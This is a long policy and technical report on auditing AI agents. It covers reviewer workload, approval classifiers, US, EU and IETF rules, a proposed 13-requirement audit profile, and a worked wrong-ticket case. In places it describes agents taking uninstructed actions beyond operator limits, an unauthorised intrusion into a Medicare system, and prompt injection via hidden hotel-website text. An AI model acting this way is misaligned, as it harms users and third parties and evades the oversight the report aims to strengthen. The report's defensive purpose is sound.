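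The evidence on attention supports this view, but the automatic checks that would replace people also make mistakes. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven automatic approval systems. The paper's own system, which first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, allowed harmful outcomes in 6.7% of cases on one benchmark, while the other six allowed them in at least 14.8%. This method doesn't work for actions that can't be tested in a copy, such as an agency's purchase of a non-refundable ticket.

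Checking a random sample of requests after the fact would probably reveal a recurring fault within a few days, but it would not stop most of the harmful purchases. If a supervisor checks 5% of the 4,800 requests, the sample contains 1.2 of the 24 harmful ones on average, and the chance that it contains at least one is about 70%.

The opposing view is that a named person should decide on every consequential action. According to Biometric Update, Dominic Forrest of iProov, which sells face verification, argues that a password or passkey cannot show whether a person or an agent gave the approval. iProov has released software that ties an approval to a live face. This would help establish who approved a purchase, but not whether they understood it, because a person can be present and still miss problems, as the participants who confidently missed defects did.

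Naming the reviewer can also lead an investigator to blame the wrong party. A reviewer with 166 requests a day may have approved a bad purchase because the deployer employed too few reviewers. An investigator who sees only the reviewer's name and signature could not tell that understaffing was the cause.

These positions conflict less once the decisions are separated by type. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for Australia's AI Safety Institute, would let automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and send high-impact or irreversible ones to people. Anthropic likewise still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Suppose rules can settle 90% of the travel company's requests, and reviewers spend ten minutes on each of the rest:

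```text
600 × 0.1           = 60 escalations an hour
60 × 10/60 ÷ 0.7    = 14.3, so 15 operators
```

The company would need about half as many reviewers, and they would spend five times as long on each request. This is an improvement only if the rules send the harmful requests to the reviewers. How well a system identifies its doubtful cases can matter more than its overall accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other needed it for 29.6%.

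Travellers should make some decisions themselves, such as whether to give up a refund, even if software would make fewer mistakes. This adds little to the total workload because each traveller decides only about their own trip. A profile should therefore require individual approval only for changes to a principal's limits and for irreversible actions above a set value. For other actions, it should allow the use of preset limits and review of a sample.

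### Measures a profile can require

To find out whether a person could have intervened, an outsider needs to know how much work that person had. A profile can require five workload figures from any deployer whose staff review requests on behalf of others. It shouldn't require them for travellers who approve their own purchases.

| Figure | How a deployer could game it | A check against this |
|---|---|---|
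| Escalation rate: requests per 100 consequential actions | Combine ten purchases in one request, or label purchases as minor | Compare the count with the services' own records |
| Time to answer: from opening a request to deciding | Tell staff to leave each request open for a minute | Compare the times with results on planted cases |
| Approval rate, by type of action | Add requests that are obviously wrong, so that staff refuse more | Compare approvals with later refunds and complaints |
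| Share of planted harmful requests that staff catch | Plant easy cases, or warn staff when they are coming | Have an outsider write the cases and choose the times |
| Highest number of requests per person per hour | List staff who are not on duty, or let several people share a login | Count requests by the verified approver in the audit records |

Audit records already contain most of the data for the escalation and approval rates. Measuring time to answer requires one extra field, recording when the person opened the request, because a request may wait in a queue for 20 minutes and then get three seconds of attention. Low on-screen activity is not a sign of carelessness. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who resolved a defect spent a larger share of the time without typing.

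*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) offers a related measure, "HITL load", which counts human interventions on successfully completed tasks. For an audit, the count should also cover failed tasks, or a deployer could hide requests that went unanswered.

Planted cases are the most direct test of attention. The gateway has to block the planted purchase whatever the reviewer answers, and the record should identify it as a test after the reviewer has answered. One person's results give only a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches 15 of 20 planted requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%. If 29 similar reviewers together catch 435 of 580, the range narrows to roughly 71% to 79%. Collecting that many results would take one planted request per person per working day for about a month. The tests would also more than double the number of harmful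 requests that reviewers see, which might make them more alert than usual. A deployer that tests only before an audit would then overstate how many harmful requests its reviewers normally catch.

In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose using approval logs and tests of whether people approve out of habit as evidence that people really control an agent. They want labour protections and safeguards against using the results to punish staff. They leave open whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work. A profile should require the team's results, not each employee's.

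The right cap on requests depends on how long each review takes. A reviewer who spends 42 minutes of each hour on reviews can handle 21 two-minute requests but only four ten-minute ones. The profile could require the deployer to set its own cap for each type of decision, test it with planted cases and report every hour in which it exceeded the cap. Reid and colleagues say that at the limit the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers, and they don't list automatic approval of the backlog as an option.

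## Which standards, guidance and laws already set such requirements

Most companies that run agents do not yet have to meet any of the requirements described so far. As of December 2026, almost everything written specifically about agents is guidance or a draft. Regulators can fine companies that break a law, but guidance and technical standards are binding only when a law or contract refers to them, and a draft may never take effect.

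### NIST's consultation

On February 17, 2026, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards and open-source protocols, and to advance research on agents' security and identity. NIST promised guidelines in the announcement but did not say what they would require. It cannot order companies to follow them, but other agencies' rules and government contracts often refer to NIST publications.

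The work closest to a common profile is a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which shows companies how to apply security standards with products they can buy. In the February concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask about much of what an outsider needs to know: how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how a company can make sure that agents keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and intent, and how it can tie an action back to the person who authorised it.

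The paper names six standards that the project might use. They are MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE, SCIM and Next Generation Access Control. SCIM automates the creation and removal of accounts across systems, and Next Generation Access Control expresses access rules as a graph of users, objects and policies. The paper also asks about tamper-proof logs, but none of the six standards protects a log against later editing.

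The planned result is a practice guide, which would describe an example system that the NCCoE has built in its laboratories. The guide would show companies one way to meet a requirement but would not oblige them to do so.

The project is still at an early stage. NIST's Ryan Galluzzo said in October that the NCCoE had received about 650 responses by email, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update. He added that standards are normally much more mature when the centre starts this kind of work. By November, the NCCoE had posted a summary of the comments on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and was inviting more on a rolling basis, but it had not yet published a draft project description. NIST's ten design tenets for agent identity are also a starting point and are not binding.

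The "SI" in the page's title stands for "super intelligence". An executive order of September 29, 2026, directed US agencies to use this term instead of "artificial intelligence", so recent federal documents about ordinary agents may not contain "AI".

### Old standards or new ones

Respondents to the concept paper disagree on whether to extend existing identity standards or design new ones. Galluzzo says more of them favor extending existing standards. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports a consensus among filings in a separate NIST consultation on agent security that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Several companies, including Okta and Twilio, asked for agents to have their own identities, with limited permissions that a company can revoke at machine speed.

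NIST takes this side in its August blog post, arguing that shared passwords, permanent keys and overly broad permissions are old problems, and that the standards for dealing with many of them already exist. It concedes that consumer agents are harder, because a shop has little or no control over how a customer's agent identifies itself. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is in the early stages of exploring ways to give agents credentials bound to their users.

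Comments under the same post make the case for new standards. The company Hushmesh argues that much of the trust depends on things existing protocols don't cover. It says an agent inherits every weakness of the company that runs it, including those in its servers, administrators and key management, and that these weaknesses add up across a chain of agents. Another commenter objects that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access.

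Hushmesh has worked on an alternative for several years, so it has an interest in the outcome. Hushmesh is right that the airline in the flight example has to trust the agency's whole setup, but the airline already does so when the agency's employees book tickets, and new identifiers would not remove the need to trust somebody. The second objection is stronger against broad permissions such as "book" than against a token that also specifies the cabin, a maximum price and a refund condition. Even with such a token, the agent can choose a bad flight within its limits.

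Extending OAuth or SPIFFE, as the larger camp favors, would let a profile's writers start with the approved parts instead of waiting years for a new design to go through standards work.

Existing US law partly addresses these issues. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer at K&L Gates, told the conference that credit card regulations currently provide the protection against agents' fraudulent purchases. There is also a body of law on delegation, but it was written for estate agents and other human representatives. Both may fit poorly when a traveller disputes a ticket that their own AI agent requested. Rinearson expects that trust in agents will need regulation in the long term.

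### US guidance on agents that exceed their instructions

On October 16, 2026, NIST published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the ten practices as voluntary. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision, though companies that deploy agents can use them too.

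The document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set. Its examples include unauthorised financial transactions. It counts an action as instructed if an attacker caused it, so it is not a control incident when hidden text on a hotel's website tricks an agent into booking the most expensive room. It could be one if the agent exceeds its spending limit without being tricked and the action is significant enough.

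Several of the practices overlap with a profile's audit requirements. Organisations should keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's steps, tool calls and reasoning. They should also preserve rejected tool calls and deny agents access to the logs. Storing the reasoning makes sense here because a laboratory is examining its own agent and doesn't have to share the text with other companies.

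Organisations should also be able to block or terminate an agent quickly and shut down affected runs automatically. After an incident, they should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including third parties that were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with those parties' response teams. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to contact Services Australia soon after recording the Medicare incident in August. But the practices appeared two months later and are voluntary.

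In a TechRadar opinion piece of December 3, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that this document leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is too harsh if it means that the practices ignore victims, since they include advice on notification. It is fair in that they address the organisation that runs the agent and do little for a company that finds an unknown agent in its systems and does not know whom to call.

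Frances Green, a lawyer writing in the National Law Review, expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. If she is right, they could matter in court even though they are voluntary. She also advises companies to reconcile the practices with their data-minimisation duties before an incident happens, because reasoning traces and rejected tool calls may contain a lot of personal data.

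More guidance may follow. More than 400 participants discussed AI incidents at a NIST workshop on May 14. Topics included common formats for incident reports, better control of agents' credentials, and traceability across agents' workflows, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response and may update its guide to log management, SP 800-92. SP 800-92 has had no meaningful update in two decades, according to Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector*.

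### Binding log rules for US agencies

One US memorandum sets binding requirements for logs, but only for federal agencies. Memorandum M-26-14, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued on May 22, 2026, requires agencies to keep security logs searchable for six months and retrievable for twelve. Agencies had to submit plans by November 18.

The memorandum replaced a stricter one from 2021, which set a baseline for priority logs of 12 months in active storage and another 18 in cheaper "cold" storage. According to the new memorandum, as quoted in Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026), keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use had proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. This is useful evidence for anyone writing a profile, because if large organisations with a legal duty to comply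 struggled with a rule that required too much data, a small deployer would probably give up sooner.

CISA's accompanying guide, the *Logging Reference Architecture*, came out in August. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) explains that CISA asks agencies to decide which data must stay searchable, which can move to cheaper storage, and which may serve as evidence and so needs storage that nobody can alter. The guide also classes the output of AI tools as derived data, not an authoritative record of events, so an AI-written summary of a break-in can help an analyst but cannot replace the log.

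These rules apply to an agency's own systems. If an outside party's agent broke into one, the agency should have a searchable record of what the agent did. But the rules do not require the agent's deployer to keep a matching record or identify itself.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The two-page accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

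The companies met administration officials on December 3 and accepted dates for some of these steps, according to a White House statement that Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* summarises:

| Deadline | What the companies accepted |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls that stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
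| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The last commitment is weaker than the others because the companies promise only to aim for the date. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets no single testing method and no common auditor, though the signatories will meet regularly to work on standards.

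The accord could still help with the problem behind the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents, because a company that monitors its models for unexpected access to outside systems might discover an intrusion before the victim does. But the auditor examines the company's controls, not the record of a particular action, and the accord gives outsiders no right to see the controls or the record. It also covers only companies that develop frontier models, so it doesn't apply to the booking agency or the airline unless they train such models themselves.

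### The IETF's audit proposal

The proposal closest to an audit profile is for an IETF working group called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT). In May 2026, Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson, Pam Dingle of Microsoft and Henk Birkholz asked the IETF for a "birds of a feather" (BoF) session, where participants discuss whether a problem is clear enough, and enough people care about it, to justify a working group. The three also produced the audit draft used throughout the earlier sections.

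The draft charter, which Birkholz (2026), in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, sent to related groups, lists four products:

- an architecture that describes the roles and the flow of data
- data models for audit records, including delegation and changes in permission
- extensions to protocols such as HTTP and OAuth, so that audit information can travel with a request
- advice on running such a system with due regard to privacy

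The group would put only the data models and protocol extensions on the standards track. It would not write audit policies or compliance rules, so a profile or law would still have to specify who must keep which records and for how long.

Thomas Fossati, an engineer at Linaro, pointed out that the proposal overlapped considerably with the work of at least four IETF groups, which cover workload identity, OAuth, transparency logs and attestation. He called this "both good and bad". The overlap means that much of the technology already exists, but also that two groups could define the same field differently and that the experts needed for AUDIT already have other commitments.

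The proponents did not dispute the overlap. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) lists six overlapping groups, including one that works on HTTP and one that works on how web bots sign requests. The request describes the work on attestation and transparency logs as profiles of existing standards, and the work on HTTP and possibly OAuth as extensions. Only the data model for records would be entirely new. This answers the objection fairly well, because no existing group is responsible for joining the separate pieces into one record. The answer would be stronger if the proponents had also said which group decides when two of them disagree.

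The IETF declined the request on July 6. The document history kept by Kühlewind includes no reason, and there is no evidence that the overlap was the cause.

AUDIT got its session at the next opportunity, IETF 127 in San Francisco in November. The agenda allotted 90 minutes, including 30 for open discussion of the scope and charter. It excluded presentations of draft solutions and placed related groups near the start. Speakers were to present three use cases: an individual user, a company that sets up cloud services, and the auditing of spoken and written conversations. The session was to end with questions to the attendees and next steps.

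There is no confirmation that the session led to a working group. As of December 2026, AUDIT is therefore still a proposal, and the record formats behind it are individual drafts. Even if a group starts in early 2027, its standards are probably several years away.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the only law considered here that will require private companies to log what their AI systems do and to let people intervene. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or serve as safety components in regulated products. These include a recruitment agent that ranks applicants, but not an agent that buys flights.

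Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the systems after their sale and follow their operation. The article specifies individual log fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result.

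Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider (roughly what this reference calls the vendor) and the deployer to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise. In the Medicare case, about 12 weeks passed between the intrusion and the agency's reading of OpenAI's email, so logs kept for six months would still have existed. But if a rejected job applicant learned after eight months that an agent had screened out their application, the logs might already have been deleted.

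Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people who supervise it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, and stop it safely with a button or similar control. It also identifies automation bias as a risk. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

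These duties cover the fifth question better than any of the US documents do, but they set no limit on how many decisions one person may review. A deployer with one well-trained reviewer for 600 requests an hour would still have trouble showing that this person had the necessary support. Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

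The articles are much weaker on chains of agents. Suppose an employer's agent asks a recruitment firm's agent for candidates, and that agent calls a third company's ranking service. Each company may have to keep logs, but Article 12 does not require a shared identifier, a record of the limits on delegated authority, or protection against later editing. All three could comply and still be unable to show which request led to a rejection. A separate article requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but it does not cover a server that receives a request from another company's agent.

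The duties on logs and oversight do not apply yet. They were due to start for most high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them with a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review. High-risk uses such as recruitment now have until December 2, 2027, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices has until August 2, 2028.

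The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. The European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn the act's general duties into testable requirements, but they missed the original deadline of April 2025. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company which follows it complies with the duties it covers.

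Their programme includes a draft standard on logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1) and work on logging tied to ISO/IEC 24970. There is no confirmation that the Commission has cited either one. Until it does, each vendor has to decide what "automatic recording of events" means for an agent, and vendors may reach different answers in good faith.

### Other guidance and a management standard

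*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, released on April 30, 2026, is non-binding guidance written by the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) with CISA and the NSA in the United States and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to the law firm Reed Smith, it focuses on systems in which several agents work together, each with its own model, tools, permissions and memory.

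According to TechInformed, operators should keep a registry of trusted agents, tie each agent's identity to an authorised role, and refuse any agent or key that is not in the registry. Agents should authenticate each other with mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both sides present a certificate.

This works well within a company, but between companies it would rule out first encounters such as the small hotel's. The guidance is about bringing agents into an organisation's own systems, so this is not an oversight. The agencies also suggest that organisations consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, since the alternatives may carry less risk.

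Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It is voluntary too, but it states that organisations remain responsible for what their agents do. The framework recommends that they limit an agent's access to tools and data, give each agent an identity that can be traced to a responsible person or department, and define when a person must approve an action, such as an irreversible payment. It also recommends checking over time whether this oversight still works. It fits an ordinary deployer such as the booking agency better than the other guidance here, but it does not specify any message or record format.

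ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an approved international standard, so a profile could refer to it as binding. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and independent certifiers can audit an organisation against it. One of its controls covers event logs, which the organisation should keep at least while an AI system is in use. The organisation can leave out controls that do not fit its risks if it justifies doing so. A certificate would show the traveller that the agency has procedures for managing AI, but not that the agency kept a record of this ticket or that the airline could match such a record with its own.

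### The five questions and the gaps

The table sorts the instruments by the question they help answer. "Binding" includes duties that the EU has adopted but do not apply yet.

| Question | Binding | Voluntary | Draft or proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which agent acted, and who runs it? | None for requests between companies | Six agencies' guidance (registry, certificates); Singapore's framework | NIST's identity project; AUDIT |
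| 2. On whose authority, and within what limits? | None | Six agencies' guidance (roles); Singapore's framework | NIST's identity project; AUDIT |
| 3. What did it do, and with what effect? | EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 (high-risk systems, from December 2027); M-26-14 (US federal agencies) | US Key Practices; ISO/IEC 42001 | AUDIT; European logging standards |
| 4. Is the record trustworthy? | None specific to agents | US Key Practices (tamper-resistant logs); CISA's logging guide; the accord, indirectly, through external auditors | NIST's identity project; AUDIT |
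| 5. Which person could have intervened, and did they? | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (high-risk systems, from December 2027) | Singapore's framework; US Key Practices (shutdown) | NIST's identity project; AUDIT; European oversight standard |

The largest gap is in the first two rows. No binding instrument in the table requires an agent to identify itself to another company's system or to prove what its principal allowed it to do. Published standards such as OAuth Token Exchange could supply much of the technology, but they are voluntary.

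The requirements in the third row are weaker than they look, because each binding rule covers only one organisation's logs at a time. No rule requires two companies to record the same identifier. AUDIT is the only entry intended to solve this, and it has no confirmed working group.

These instruments do not cover ordinary consumer purchases. If an agent buys the wrong flight ticket, for example, the purchase involves no high-risk system under the EU AI Act and no US federal agency. The NCCoE has added consumer uses to its project but has not published any requirements for them.

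None of these instruments sets a deadline for telling a system's owner that an agent has entered the system without permission. The US Key Practices recommend telling the owner, and the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, but only to the authorities. Data breach laws may apply in some cases. Today, a company could wait as long as OpenAI did in the Medicare case without breaking any of the agent-specific rules in the table.

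## A minimal profile written out and tested on one case

The requirements from the earlier sections fit into a profile with 13 entries. The profile is an illustration built from the sources, and no standards body has written or adopted it. Its time limits, such as 15 minutes for a token, were chosen for this example.

The profile has two levels. The internal level is for low-stakes agents inside one organisation, such as an agent that sorts the booking agency's holiday requests. The cross-company level is for consequential actions on other companies' systems. The level depends on the action, because otherwise a deployer could label an agent "internal" and still let it buy tickets. The numbers in the table refer to five questions an outsider needs answered: which agent acted (1), on whose authority (2), with what effect (3), whether the record is trustworthy (4), and which person could have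 stepped in (5).

| | Requirement | Base standard | Internal | Cross-company | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each agent instance has its own credential and proves that it holds the key | DPoP | MUST | MUST | 1 | Use a copied token without the key; the service refuses |
| 2 | The token names the principal, the current agent, the limits and an expiry time at most 15 minutes away | OAuth Token Exchange, Rich Authorization Requests | MUST | MUST | 2 | Leave out the agent's name; the service refuses |
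| 3 | No hop widens the limits, and the service checks every hop back to the principal | None | SHOULD | MUST | 2 | Drop a limit at the middle hop; the service refuses |
| 4 | The service checks whether the issuer has revoked the token | Token Status List (draft) | SHOULD | SHOULD | 2 | Revoke a token, wait ten minutes and use it; the service refuses |
| 5 | Every company passes on the trace identifier, and services refuse consequential requests without one | W3C Trace Context | SHOULD | MUST | 3 | Send a known identifier and look for it in the next request |
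| 6 | Caller and service each record every consequential action or refusal, with its outcome | None yet | MUST | MUST | 3 | Place a test order and compare the two records |
| 7 | Companies record the limits a person approved, each delegation and each permission change | None | SHOULD | MUST | 2 | Change a limit and replay the permissions |
| 8 | The agent cannot alter the records; across companies, an outside log also registers them within a minute | SCITT, COSE Receipts | MUST | MUST | 4 | Edit a stored record; verification fails |
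| 9 | The deployer keeps records and instance details for 12 months; across companies, it also publishes a contact and answers justified requests within ten days | None | MUST | MUST | 1, 3 | Request the records of a planted trace |
| 10 | Actions that exceed a limit, and irreversible ones above a set value, wait for the person responsible; silence means refusal | None; CIBA covers part | SHOULD | MUST | 5 | Leave a question unanswered; nothing happens |
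| 11 | A signed approval covers one action with exact parameters | None | Not required | MUST | 5 | Attach an economy approval to a business-class order; the service refuses |
| 12 | A named role can stop the agent, and the reply lists what has already happened | None | MUST | MUST | 5 | Stop a chain halfway through a task |
| 13 | Deployers whose staff approve requests report the staff's workload | None | Not required | MUST | 5 | Compare the report with the audit records |

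An employer that controls both the agent and the system the agent enters needs only six MUST requirements, because it can compare requests on its own authorisation server and order its own staff to hand over a log. The cross-company level mainly adds a chain of limits that both companies can check, a shared identifier, a log that neither company controls and an approval that the service can verify.

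Only requirements 1, 2, 5 and 8 rest mainly on approved standards. A formal ISO/IEC profile would have to list the other nine as gaps, so for now they are proposals for what to standardise.

### Auditing the wrong ticket

Suppose the traveller complains in January, and a consumer organisation appoints an auditor. At first the auditor has only the ticket, a non-refundable business-class fare of 372 euros plus the agency's fee.

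1. The auditor gives the airline the booking reference. The airline finds the record that its reservation system wrote when it issued the ticket. This record contains the trace identifier `8a3c…d613` and a delegation chain that names the agency and the assistant app's company.
2. The auditor sends the trace identifier to the contacts that both companies publish, and each returns its matching records.
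3. The auditor checks the signatures and receipts. An outside log registered the agency's records within a minute of each event, so the agency cannot have rewritten them after the complaint.
4. The auditor puts the records in order by their parent identifiers.

| Time (UTC) | Recorder | Content | Event | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:01 | Assistant app | The traveller approves economy, refundable, up to 400 euros | `3d70…b1e8` | None |
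| 10:02 | Assistant app | It passes the same limits to the agency's agent | `5c1e…f836` | `3d70…b1e8` |
| 10:04 | Agency's authorisation server | It issues a token for economy, up to 380 euros | `4be1…5f22` | `5c1e…f836` |
| 10:05 | Agency's agent | It orders an economy ticket for up to 380 euros | `91b4…07ce` | `5c1e…f836` |
| 10:06 | Airline's agent | It requests fare F-2207 in economy | `e02d…4a19` | `91b4…07ce` |
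| 10:06 | Reservation system | It issues a non-refundable business-class ticket for 372 euros; approval: none | `c7a2…4f63` | `e02d…4a19` |

The refund condition disappears at 10:04, when the agency's server removed it. The app's company still has the traveller's original message, which contains the word "refundable" and whose hash matches the one in the 10:01 record, so the traveller's agent made no mistake. The airline recorded the agency's order as it arrived, and that copy matches the order the agency sent, so the condition was not lost in transit.

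The auditor also checks the permission in force at 10:05. It no longer mentioned refunds, so the agency's order stayed within it.

The airline is responsible for the second fault, the cabin, because its reservation system sold a business-class seat under a token that allowed only economy. It also shares responsibility for the first fault, because under Requirement 3 it had to compare the tokens back to the traveller's own limits, and that comparison would have failed.

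Finally, the auditor searches the trace for a question to the traveller and finds none. Under requirement 10, the agency's agent had to ask before it gave up the refund. Kühlewind and Birkholz want a missed escalation to appear as an identifiable record, but an agent that failed to detect the need to ask is unlikely to write one. The auditor has to infer the omission from a limit that disappeared without an approval.

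The records don't show whether a refundable economy seat was still on sale, because the agency did not have to keep its fare searches. The auditor can identify both faults without those searches. Which company owes the traveller money is a legal question, but the traveller now knows which company to approach about each fault.

### Removing one requirement at a time

If the profile is minimal, removing any MUST should leave one of the five questions unanswered:

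| Removed | What the auditor can no longer establish | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Credential | Whether the agency's agent placed the order or someone with a copied token did | 1 |
| 2. Token contents | Whether the agency ever received a refund condition that the traveller had authorised | 2 |
| 3. Narrowing | Whether the agency was free to drop the condition | 2 |
| 4. Revocation check | Nothing | None |
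| 5. Trace identifier | Whether this ticket resulted from this request, unless the agency cooperates | 3 |
| 6. Action records | Whether the agency ordered business class or the airline chose it | 3 |
| 7. Permission records | Who removed the condition, and when | 2 |
| 8. Protection of records | Whether the agency edited its records after the complaint | 4 |
| 9. Retention and answers | Which software was behind instance `7f3a91c2`, and what the agency did, if it has deleted its records | 1, 3 |
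| 10. Escalation | Whose decision it was to give up the refund | 5 |
| 11. Exact approval | Whether a "yes" from the traveller was for this ticket or another one | 5 |
| 12. Stop | Who could have halted the order after 10:05 | 5 |
| 13. Workload | Nothing in this case | 5, where staff approve |

The revocation check fails the test because it prevents harm but does not help explain it, so it is only a SHOULD. Even if the traveller had withdrawn permission, the permission records would show the withdrawal, and the airline's record would show that it sold the ticket anyway. Requirement 13 has no effect here because the traveller decides about the refund. It matters when an employee with 166 requests a day approves a bad purchase.

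Requirements 10 and 12 pass only on a generous reading, because "Who could have intervened?" can be answered without them, though the answer might be "nobody". They stay because the profile is also meant to let a person intervene.

The test shows that each MUST contributes something, but a shorter list with different requirements might work equally well. The test also covers only one kind of case, and a leak of medical data might need a field that a flight booking does not.

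### Testing products against the profile

A conformance test sends a product a fixed message and compares the response with the expected result. The test for requirement 3 could look like this:

```json
{
  "test": "refund-limit-dropped",
  "requirement": 3,
  "principal_limits": {
    "cabin": "economy", "refundable": true, "max_price_eur": 400
  },
  "token_limits": {
    "cabin": "economy", "max_price_eur": 380
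  },
  "order": {
    "cabin": "economy", "refundable": false, "price_eur": 372
  },
  "expected": {
    "decision": "deny",
    "ticket_issued": false,
    "refusal_recorded": true
  }
}
```

A service that refused every order would pass this test, so the suite also needs valid messages that the service must accept. The OpenID Foundation's *For info/feedback* describes two tests of this kind for FAPI, a security profile used in open banking. A server must accept a list of permissions in either order, and it must not reject a customer's network address for being in the newer IPv6 format.

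Tests also need to check that a server accepts small clock differences and rejects large ones. *FAPI 2.0 Security Profile* (Fett, Tonge and Heenan, 2025) notes that a difference of a few hundred milliseconds between two clocks can make a server reject a token as "issued in the future". It therefore requires authorisation servers to accept tokens dated up to 10 seconds ahead and to reject those dated more than 60 seconds ahead. An agent profile could adopt the same values.

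The airline also needs somewhere to run these tests without selling real seats. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity network with a profile based on FAPI, requires each authorisation server to provide an endpoint that supports conformance testing.

Testing a whole chain requires deliberate faults, with the tester playing one of the companies:

| Planted fault | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The tester, as the agency, leaves out the trace identifier | The airline refuses the order and records the refusal |
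| The tester, as the agency, presents a token that expired two minutes ago | The airline refuses the order and records the refusal |
| The tester, as the assistant app, never answers a question about the refund | The agency's agent orders nothing, and the agency records that the question expired |

Tests written by one team can contain that team's misunderstandings, so two vendors should independently build the profile from the text and connect their products before anyone declares it finished. The OpenID Foundation did this for two digital credential protocols. Over several rounds, products passed more than 90% of the tests for one protocol and 87% for the other. The working group then confirmed in July 2026 that the tests were ready. Sixteen organisations took part, according to The Paypers' *OpenID Foundation completes digital identity conformance tests*.

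Agent protocols have started to work this way. According to a conference talk description by Carleton (2026), an MCP maintainer, the July 2026 version of MCP was the first to require conformance tests as part of the process for changing the specification. Model Context Protocol's *Conformance tests required for final SEPs* gives two reasons for the rule. A failed test can reveal that the specification is ambiguous, and if the tests fall behind the specification, a product could be "100% compliant" while lacking major features. A published score therefore needs careful reading. Model Context Protocol calculates the pass rates of its official software kits from required tests only and leaves out tests marked as pending.

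A laboratory test also gives little evidence of whether a company will later switch off its audit log. Requirement 9 allows a simple check on live systems. The tester places a small order, waits a month, and asks each company for its records of that order's trace.

### FAPI as a precedent

FAPI is the closest precedent with a long record. In open banking, customers let outside apps read their bank accounts or make payments, so banks have to accept requests from software they did not write. OAuth left too many choices open for this purpose, so FAPI 2.0 selects nine published specifications and fixes many of their options. For example, the one-time code an app exchanges for a token must expire within 60 seconds. A narrower profile built on FAPI may restrict the remaining options but may not remove a mandatory rule. ConnectID's profile allows only one of FAPI's two ways of binding a token to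 its holder and limits tokens to ten minutes.

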